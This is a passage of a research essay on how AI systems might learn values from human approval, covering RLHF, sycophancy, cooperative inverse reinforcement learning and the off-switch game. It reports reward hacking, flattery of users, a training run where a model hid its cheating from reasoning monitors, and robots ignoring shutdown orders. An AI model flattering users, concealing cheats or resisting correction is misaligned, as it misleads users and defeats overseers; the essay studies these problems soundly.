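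The agent's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell. Because the agent measured its performance by that reward, it could not have detected the problem itself, and someone outside had to count the goals.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready to be left alone when the burden of one more piece of feedback would outweigh the resulting improvement in its internal model. In their simulations, each doubling of the feedback cut the model's error about tenfold, so a caregiver who left slightly too early could do a lot of damage. They concede that a learner can only roughly estimate the benefit of more feedback, and suggest that cultural evolution might set the length of childhood instead.

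The formula has another weakness, which these experiments could not reveal because the agent had no influence over P. If the internal model predicted 0.5 for an action the real caregiver would reward with 0.4, an agent that could move freely would get more reward by doing it out of the caregiver's sight.

### Praise as a message

The agent in the grid treats approval as something to collect, but people often give praise to communicate which actions are correct. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, uses the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk up a path to the house without trampling the flowers. She gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido takes the biscuits to mean "that was correct", he will soon walk straight up the path to the house. If he just wants biscuits, he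 will get more by walking up the path, going back and repeating this indefinitely.

Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people have in mind by asking 39 adults to train a series of virtual dogs. Each dog made a single move on a grid of nine tiles, and the participant responded on a scale that ran from a mild shock, through scolding and praise, to several treats. The experimenters then looked for loops on the grid where a dog's rewards would outweigh its punishments. They compared the two using each participant's own opinion of how many treats or words of praise would make up for a shock or a scolding.

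Of the 39 participants, 36 had created at least one profitable loop. Fifteen had mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen had rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog seeking only treats could have earned them by walking back and forth along it. In a follow-up with 80 more people, loops were about equally common whether the scale offered only physical treatment, such as shocks and biscuits, or only words.

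The owner could remove the loop by rewarding Fido only when he enters the house, or by punishing each step back more than she rewards each step forward. People rarely think of this, perhaps because they seldom need to with other people. One exception was the girl who tipped out her crumbs to sweep them up again, which her father noticed.

A learner that treats praise as a message tries to infer what the teacher wants. Suppose Fido thinks it equally likely that his owner wants him on the path or in the garden, and that she praises a correct move 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. After she praises one step along the path, the chance that she wants him there is

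(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

After being praised a second time, Fido is about 99% sure that the path is right. He has no reason to go back for more praise, because he would learn almost nothing new from it. He also will not change his mind when the praise stops, since silence from an owner who has gone indoors is not evidence that the path was wrong. Treating praise as information can therefore explain why Allen continues to write clearly, and it also removes the loops.

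Punishment seems to work similarly. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys its message to be as effective as a harmful one.

This may explain why machines have often learned poorly from human trainers. Ho and colleagues noted in *Social is special* that when people train reward-maximising machines by hand, the machines often unlearn what they first learned or pick up unintended habits that the trainers fail to notice. The trainers use feedback to communicate, but the machines treat it only as reward to maximise.

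Understanding the message still doesn't make a learner act on it. Ho and colleagues programmed the learner that interprets praise in their models to do whatever it thinks the teacher wants. Allen must have had some reason to care what his mentor thought, and a robot would need one too. One possible reason is Byrnes's "Approval Reward", a hypothetical innate drive to do what admired people would approve of.

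### Babies who manage their mothers' smiles

A learner that seeks approval can get it by behaving well or by directly influencing the person who gives it. Human infants appear to do the latter within their first four months.

Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015), in *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, analysed weekly recordings of 13 mothers and their infants, made when the infants were between 4 and 17 weeks old. Using a method related to inverse reinforcement learning, they considered four possible goals: maximising the time when both partners were smiling, only the mother was, only the infant was, or neither was. For each goal, they calculated when the infant should start and stop smiling, given how mothers usually react, and compared this with what the infant did. They then repeated the analysis for the mothers.

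Ten of the 13 mothers behaved as if they wanted both partners to smile. Eleven of the 13 infants behaved as if they wanted their mother to smile while they did not. If an infant never smiled, her mother would smile a lot at first but give up after a few seconds. The infants tended to smile again about a second after they had stopped, which kept their mothers smiling with little smiling of their own.

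Ruvolo and colleagues then programmed the infants' timing into Diego-San, a childlike robot, and had it face 32 students. The students spent more time smiling alone at the robot when it used this timing than when it mirrored their smiles or replayed smiles from its session with the previous student. The replayed smiles had the same general rhythm but took no account of what the student was doing, so the effect depended on responding to the other person. The students gave better ratings to sessions with more shared smiling, so the infants' strategy was not what they liked best, even though it made them smile more.

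None of this requires an infant to know what she is doing, and Ruvolo and colleagues do not claim that she does. She may also stop smiling for another reason, such as to calm herself down. *Smiling in time* (Salvadori, Messinger and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to both interpretations. The study recorded 58 infants with their mothers, fathers and a stranger at four and eight months. When four-month-olds and their mothers were both smiling, the infants stopped at more than eight times the mothers' rate, as one would expect if infants simply tire of smiling sooner. But the mothers stopped smiling about twice as fast when the infant was not smiling. An infant's smile prolongs an adult's, so an infant who wanted to be smiled at would have good reason to smile now and then.

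Whether the infants intend the effect matters little to a designer, because a drive for approval rewards anything that produces approval. A four-month-old can get it by smiling at the right moment, without doing anything her mother would regard as good. She can't do much harm this way, but a more capable learner would have many more ways of influencing the person who judges it.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

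In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines a primary emotion of "unconditional love for all humans". His method had two stages:

1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire what they have learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness rewards those machines and human unhappiness punishes them.

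This is a caregiver-directed drive on a grand scale, with the whole of humanity as the caregiver.

Yudkowsky objected that the galaxy might end up covered in tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He set out his reasons in *Magical Categories* (2008), beginning with a story that he admits may not be true. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passed every test on their own photographs. It failed on new ones because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds instead of tanks.

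An image of four pixels, each black or white, has 2⁴ = 16 possible versions, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of sorting those versions into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the versions, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting still fit every label. With a realistic image, the labelled examples cover almost none of the possibilities. The rule a machine learns depends on how it generalises, and the labels don't guarantee that it will exclude a molecular smiley face. People exclude it easily because they know what they want the category for.

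Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human being. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than people.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard. He argues that a very intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, that its concepts are vague and that its designers make mistakes, so it would have good reason to believe them if they told it that covering the galaxy with smiley faces was a mistake. Loosemore thinks the scenario works only for a machine that treats its own conclusions as infallible, which would contradict what it knew about itself. He recommends designs in which many weak constraints act together, as he thinks they do in the human brain,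 so that no single badly written goal can take over. He also favours code that checks plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered such a check, but worried that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore questions why a machine that is supposed to consult people before acting would alter their brains before consulting them.

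Hibbard and Loosemore were partly right about recognition, since language models trained on a wide range of human writing can now explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. But knowing that its designers would disapprove does not give a machine a reason to stop. If a machine built to produce smiles knows its reasoning is fallible, it should double-check that its plan will produce them. It has no reason to start preferring happiness to smiles unless its design makes it care what the designers meant, which Loosemore's checking code is intended to do.

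Yudkowsky's second objection applies even if the machine counts only real smiles on real human faces. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design seems to work. Once it is strong enough, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then manufacture things its classifier counted as people agreeing.

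No machine has the powers this argument assumes. However, the looping agent in the grid shows a small version of the first half of the problem, since it found things that its model of approval scored highly but its caregiver did not want. Infants show that a learner that wants smiles naturally influences whoever is judging it.

### Training language models on human feedback

Developers have been rewarding machines for human approval for years, though with written answers instead of smiles. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It usually gives each answer a score r, and treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

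1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers with high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits how much the language model can exploit mistakes in the scores.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that training a reward model on people's comparisons of answers resembles how their agent learns. The people act as caregivers, and the reward model takes over when they are absent. The reward model can also fail in the same way as their agent. They cite Jeremy Tien and colleagues, who found that reward models trained on comparisons often rely on features that merely accompany good behaviour in the training examples.

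In other respects the analogy is poor. A child can go on learning from her internalised approval in situations her parents never saw. A language model is normally deployed as a fixed policy, without its reward model. It is closer to the agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left, which did worst in the grids with five obstacles. It can't unlearn its trained behaviour when approval stops, but it also has no internal reward from which to learn better behaviour.

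A child also gets most of her approval from a few people who know her, see what her actions lead to, and live with the results, whereas a language model gets its approval from many strangers who mostly see only the answer. If the answer contains bad medical advice, the person who rated it will not see what happens when somebody follows it. Minsky's rule that praise should count only when it comes from an attachment figure has no equivalent for language models.

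### Flattery

Since raters judge answers by how good they seem, a model can gain approval by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found it in five AI assistants from several companies. They also found that, in the human comparisons used in training, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it agreed with a person's existing views.

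A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one. The formula above then gives flattery an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. A model trained only to maximise its score will flatter every time, even though 40% of raters prefer the honest answer. The penalty for moving away from the original model softens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

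In the best-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model was flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in standard tests, and users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

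The problem was much wider than one update. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers higher and were more eager to use the model again.

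That last result is the most troubling for teaching values through approval, because the users were rewarding behaviour that made them worse at repairing their relationships. More feedback of the same kind would have made the reward model better at predicting what they liked, and so made the flattery worse. Unlike the looping agent's failure, which called for more data, sycophancy has to be corrected by judges who can see what the model's advice leads to.

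### Disapproval that teaches silence

Disapproval can also teach the wrong lesson. A boy whose parents scold him when he admits to breaking a vase may learn to be careful with vases, or he may learn not to admit things. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that had the second result. The model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant for its answers, accidentally applied to this reasoning too.

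During training, the model used cheating-related words in its reasoning 61% less often, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of cheats it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of cheats rose in line with the signs of cheating, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46.

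In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released, and Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The result fits the formula for internalised approval. A learner can avoid disapproval by changing what it does or by changing what the caregiver sees, and training will favour whichever is easier. If cheating helps a model pass its tests and admitting it brings a penalty, the easiest course is to cheat and not admit it.

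Cheating is not inevitable, and some developers seem to have reduced it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Testers have to look for cheating in the finished work to confirm such an improvement, because Google's model would also have seemed to improve if they had judged it by what it wrote about itself.

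## Inferring what the caregiver wants: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A child can learn what her father wants by acting and seeing whether he approves, but she can also work it out beforehand by watching him. If he climbs over a pile of cushions to reach a toy dog while a toy duck lies at his feet, he evidently prefers the dog.

The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues call this kind of reasoning the naive utility calculus. They propose that children assume people weigh the reward of an outcome against the effort or sacrifice needed to get it, so children learn most from choices that require some. The father's climb sets a minimum on how strongly he prefers the dog, just as the gardener's detour sets one on how much she values her flower bed. If the duck had been behind the cushions instead, he might have picked the dog because it was easier to reach.

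In 2017 Shari Liu and colleagues found an early form of this reasoning in ten-month-olds. The infants watched an animated character jump a higher wall for one target than it would for another. When both targets were equally easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the character went to the one it had worked less hard for, as infants tend to do when something surprises them.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is an attempt to give machines a similar ability. It also assumes that the person knows the machine is trying to learn and can choose to help it, an assumption the experiments with infants did not need.

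### The game

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as an expert who acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out most teaching. Someone who makes a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot little about the task. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate.

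CIRL therefore describes a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. It has these parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world, such as which cups are clean
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s turns into state s′ after both have acted
- Θ, the set of preferences the human might have, of which θ is her actual one
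- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which depends on her preference
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and preference, which both players know
- γ, the discount on later rewards

θ is drawn at random at the start, and only the human sees it. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected total reward.

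Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a separate reward for either activity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stipulate that the robot's only motive is to maximise the human's reward, and the rest of the theory deals with how the robot learns what that reward is.

### From two players to one

The game appears extremely hard to solve. The robot has to interpret the human's action, but the human chooses that action partly by how she expects the robot to interpret it, the robot has to allow for that, and so on without end. For cooperative games in which every player has private information, the time known methods need can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

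CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, the human's preference. An imaginary coach who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ, could direct them. Before each step, the coach gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "if you want tea, fill the kettle, and if you want coffee, open the grinder". The human applies the rule to her preference, and if she fills the kettle, the coach concludes that she wants tea.

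The coach's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the situation. Each hidden state is just a state of the world paired with a value of θ, so a game with 100 world states and 10 possible preferences has 1,000 hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any pair of policies in the game has an equivalent in the coach's problem. They also proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ, not the history of the game.

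Reducing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) assumes that the human and the robot agree on all their rules for acting before the human learns what she wants. Real people and robots don't do this. Large POMDPs are also hard to solve exactly, so the reduction made CIRL more manageable but still not practical.

### Paperclips and staples

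A small example from the same paper shows why an honest expert can be a bad teacher. A human wants paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she considers only the reward from her own turn, she makes two staples, for a reward of 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that assumes she is an expert acting alone infers only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so 90 staples seem to be worth 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each item. The robot therefore makes 90 staples, which are actually worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her.

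If she makes one of each, she earns slightly less on her own turn, but the robot infers that she values the two items equally, so it makes 50 of each.

| She makes | Her turn | Robot's average θ | Robot makes | Robot's turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

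She gives up 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.10 on the robot's. More generally, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so she should make two staples only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Similarly, she should make two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each, whereas an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. Even if the robot knows she will choose this way, it still responds to each of her choices as before, so neither player has a reason to change.

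The example shows that teaching can help, but most people in it would gain nothing from teaching. The instructive policy raises the average total over all values of θ from 69 to about 69.3.

The benefit was clearer in a simulation where the human had more to teach. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half the available time, and the robot then had to find its own way from a random position. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, instructive demonstrations left the robot with a better estimate of what the human valued and a better policy. They worked best when the robot expected the human to be good at the task but not perfect. Many different preferences lead to the same perfect route, so a robot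 that expected perfection could not tell them apart.

### Reading actions as messages

People do teach this way, and they expect learners to notice. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built this expectation into CIRL. In their version the human is pedagogic, meaning that she considers what the robot will conclude from her actions. The robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her actions as those of someone who is considering this. They replaced the perfectly rational human with one who makes mistakes, but seldom expensive ones. The probability that she chooses an action is proportional to

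exp(β × Q)

where Q is the total reward the pair can expect after that action and β measures how reliable she is. If one action is worth 1 more than another, she prefers it about 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

They tested this in a simulated kitchen. A cook wants soup, which needs tomatoes and toast, but her robot thinks she is making salad, which also needs spinach. On her second turn she does nothing. If the robot assumes she acts as though it already knew the recipe, it learns nothing useful from her inaction. A pragmatic robot infers that a cook who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, and correctly switches to soup.

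With four recipes and a β of 5, the pragmatic robot and its cook made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With a perfectly rational cook, the figures were 100% and 71%. With a very unreliable cook (β = 1), they were 29% and 24%, so reading her actions as messages helps little if she acts almost at random.

The players also have to give each signal the same meaning. If the cook can press a red or a blue button, the robot could take blue to mean "bring the blue bowl" or "bring the red bowl", and either would work if both players expected it. People usually converge on the obvious reading without discussion. Fisac and colleagues leave open how a robot would acquire this sense of what is obvious.

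### When one action is enough

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of games in which a pragmatic robot needs only one action to be sure of the human's goal. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. The person wants either a low shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top.

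Suppose the robot initially gives the low shape a 20% chance, and the person puts her block at the side. A literal robot, which assumes she is just building, reasons that someone who wanted the low shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. The chance of the low shape rises to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. Putting her own block on top would also have ruled out the low shape, so the person cannot get it, however rational the robot assumes she is. This happens whenever the robot initially assigns the low shape a probability below one in three.

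A pragmatic robot also considers what the person would have done if she wanted the tall shape. She would have put her block on top, because that would make her goal unambiguous, whereas the robot might misunderstand a block at the side. So when she puts her block at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the low shape and completes it.

The method works when each goal has its own signalling actions and the human can use them without losing reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning then gives optimal play for the whole game, and their algorithm needs little more computation than planning with a known goal. The proof assumes a perfectly rational human and does not cover games in which two goals share a signal. The only demonstration is the simulated block game.

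Other researchers have worried that pragmatic robots depend too much on whether people really mean to teach. The block game shows why. If one person in five wants the low shape, the rules above lead to these success rates:

| | Person who signals | Person who just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with someone who just builds because half the people who want the tall shape happen to start at the side, and the robot infers that they want the low one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong. Someone who got the low shape by accident can put her block on top next time, but someone who wants the low shape from the literal robot can do nothing to get it. This is a good reply for a robot that someone will use often and whose mistakes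 are easy to undo.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved CIRL only in toy problems with perhaps ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied it to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either makes a mistake.

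PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so it mainly learned from its early rewards to place almost none. Even the best of several improved versions built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding how to act. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the human will do next. It uses these predictions to simulate possible futures before it acts, much as AlphaZero does in chess. Tested with the same simulated human, it built 27% of the house.

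The simulated human mattered as much as the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated humans that maximised reward, but these built much faster than real people and were poor at predicting real people's actions. Simulated humans that only imitated recordings of five real players made more realistic moves but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning matched people best. Working alone, this simulated human took about 245 actions to build 90% of a house. With AssistanceZero's help, it took about 179 and finished slightly more of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a skilled human helper, as developers do in the first stage of training a chatbot, saved only about 4 actions.

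Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were most impressed by how it responded to correction. When it built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks itself.

In one failed experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make PPO's task easier by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, instead of using a reward shared with the human. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

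They suggest training language models in the same way, with conversations in place of blocks and a hidden description of what the user wants in place of the house. A programming assistant could earn its reward by passing tests that the user never sees, so it would gain nothing by persuading the user that faulty code worked, which would remove one incentive for sycophancy. But someone would have to write those tests, and there is no collection of human values comparable to the finished houses that the designers used as goals in Minecraft.

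### How well a pair can learn together

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of finding the best way to cooperate. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an efficient method can guarantee when a human and an assistant play many rounds and must develop their signals as they go. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the reward.

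Trying every combination of policies is impractical. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ possible policies for the human and 5⁵ for the assistant, or about 30 billion pairs. The new algorithms avoid this search and guarantee, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. This limit applies to the worst case, so a particular human and assistant may do much better.

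Learning can be slow. In the basic version, the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the same reduction takes only about 100 times as many. An inherited convention for communicating would be a much cruder code of this kind.

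The two players also have different roles in the proof. The human should seldom change what her actions mean, and the assistant should adapt quickly when she does. Both have to follow their prescribed algorithms, and the assistant has to observe the true reward after each round, but a household robot could not rely on either condition.

### Why uncertainty makes correction welcome

A robot that is uncertain about θ has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this idea to one decision. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, could be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it continue or switch it off.

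For example, a robot tidying a study is about to shred a pile of old papers. It thinks there is an 80% chance that its owner will be glad of the space, worth 10, and a 20% chance that she needs the papers, worth −30. Its options have these expected values:

- shred now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for her decision: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best because she will stop the robot in exactly the cases where shredding would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. This gives the robot a reason to wait without a separate drive to obey.

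The case for waiting weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 4.5, which is still better than the 2 from shredding without asking. If she is wrong more than 43% of the time, the robot should shred without asking. If the robot were 99% sure that she wanted the papers gone, that threshold would fall to about 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider ignoring the human reasonable in some cases. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

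Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want can't propose useful actions. The game also leaves out other sources of information about U. A robot with access to them might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### When the robot's model is wrong

All of this assumes that the robot's confidence is justified. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that may disobey orders if it thinks they don't serve the human's preferences. If its model is correct, such a robot does better than one that always obeys, because people sometimes give orders they would regret.

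A robot with an incomplete model of human preferences can do worse than one that simply obeys. Suppose a robot's model of its owner's preferences covers dirt and electricity but not noise. At midnight, she tells it to stop vacuuming. No preference about dirt or electricity explains the order well, so the robot attributes it to human error and keeps vacuuming. In simulations, robots whose models lacked something the human cared about disobeyed too often. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a purely obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too much in the model rather than too little.

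They also propose a test in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether the orders fit its model. If many of them would be mistakes under any preference the model allows, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. A trial of ten orders prevented much of the damage from incomplete models and caused no long-run loss when the model was complete.

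Carey (2017) replies in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a fault in the robot can also spoil the test. A robot with a single category, "put the pan away", for both dry and wet pans would predict its owner's behaviour perfectly, pass the trial, and then put wet pans in the cupboard. If it instead confused switching off with carrying on, it could ignore every order to stop.

His main example depends on a single sign error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. This robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so it has nothing to learn from an order to shut down and ignores it. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These cases lower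 the average by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human expects to lose overall.

The same thing happens if the robot's starting beliefs give the truth zero probability. The robot learns from evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility explains what it has seen, so a probability of zero stays at zero. A robot that starts out certain that its owner doesn't care about noise will never learn that she does, however often she complains.

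Carey shows that hard-wiring the robot to shut down on command restores a positive result, unless the robot can avoid situations where the command works. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a robot could fit within CIRL. The off-switch argument would then be a useful second safeguard.

### Preferences and mistakes look the same

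Even a robot that has no bugs and has seen everything its owner will ever do could misunderstand her completely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R plus a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

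Many different pairs give the same result. The gardener who always walks around her flower bed might:

- love flowers and plan well;
- hate flowers and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants;
- want nothing at all, and walk that way regardless.

Watching her for longer can't help, because all three predict every step she takes. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function.

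Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, fails here too. Reversing the signs of the reward and the planner turns the sensible account of the gardener into the perverse one, and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Her real biases take much longer to describe than a planner that does whatever she does, so the simplest accounts are among the absurd ones.

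They answer that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't learn from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. CIRL avoids the problem by making such an assumption at the outset, usually that people choose better options more often than worse ones. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a robot that assumes errors are random will take a repeated mistake for a preference. For example, if a man checks his phone all evening and regrets it, the robot may infer that he wanted to spend the evening that way.

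### Whether there is one true θ

CIRL also assumes that θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that for human values it does not, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights to learn, for example when a moderator has to balance free expression against users' safety.

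A common reply is that a robot could keep several objectives separate instead of combining them into a single number. It would discard any option that is worse than another on every objective and treat the rest as incomparable. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement, but objects that the robot still has to choose among the remaining options. It must either apply weights after all, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and people can't answer every such question.

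People face the same difficulty, though. A mother with one free evening and two unhappy children has to choose, even if there is no correct answer. A robot that chose as she would, and asked her about the hardest cases, would be about as good as a conscientious human helper, which may be enough for a household even though it doesn't prove the robot is aligned.

CIRL's supporters have a partial answer to the separate problem of values that change. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, the preference can differ in every round, but it cannot change in response to what the assistant does. They proved that learning faces fundamental limits if it can. Children and caregivers change each other constantly, and Spizzirri expects capable AI to change what words such as "consent" mean to people. He mainly objects to specifications that stop updating. A CIRL robot keeps updating its beliefs about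 θ, but only within the set of possibilities its designer gave it.

### What innate biases could add

CIRL starts with a robot that already serves one particular human, recognises her actions and has a sensible idea of what they might mean. Innate drives could help with all of this except the willingness to serve. A drive to watch and please a caregiver is a drive to get something from her, whereas the CIRL robot's objective is, by definition, her reward.

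An attention bias toward the caregiver would help the robot find evidence of what she wants. In the formal game, the human's actions are already labelled as hers, but in a kitchen the robot has to separate them from the movements of the cat, the curtains and the guests, and notice her glance just before she moved the knife. A robot that looked where she looked might also discover that she cared about something missing from its model, such as the noise at midnight, though its designer would still have to let it add new possibilities to Θ.

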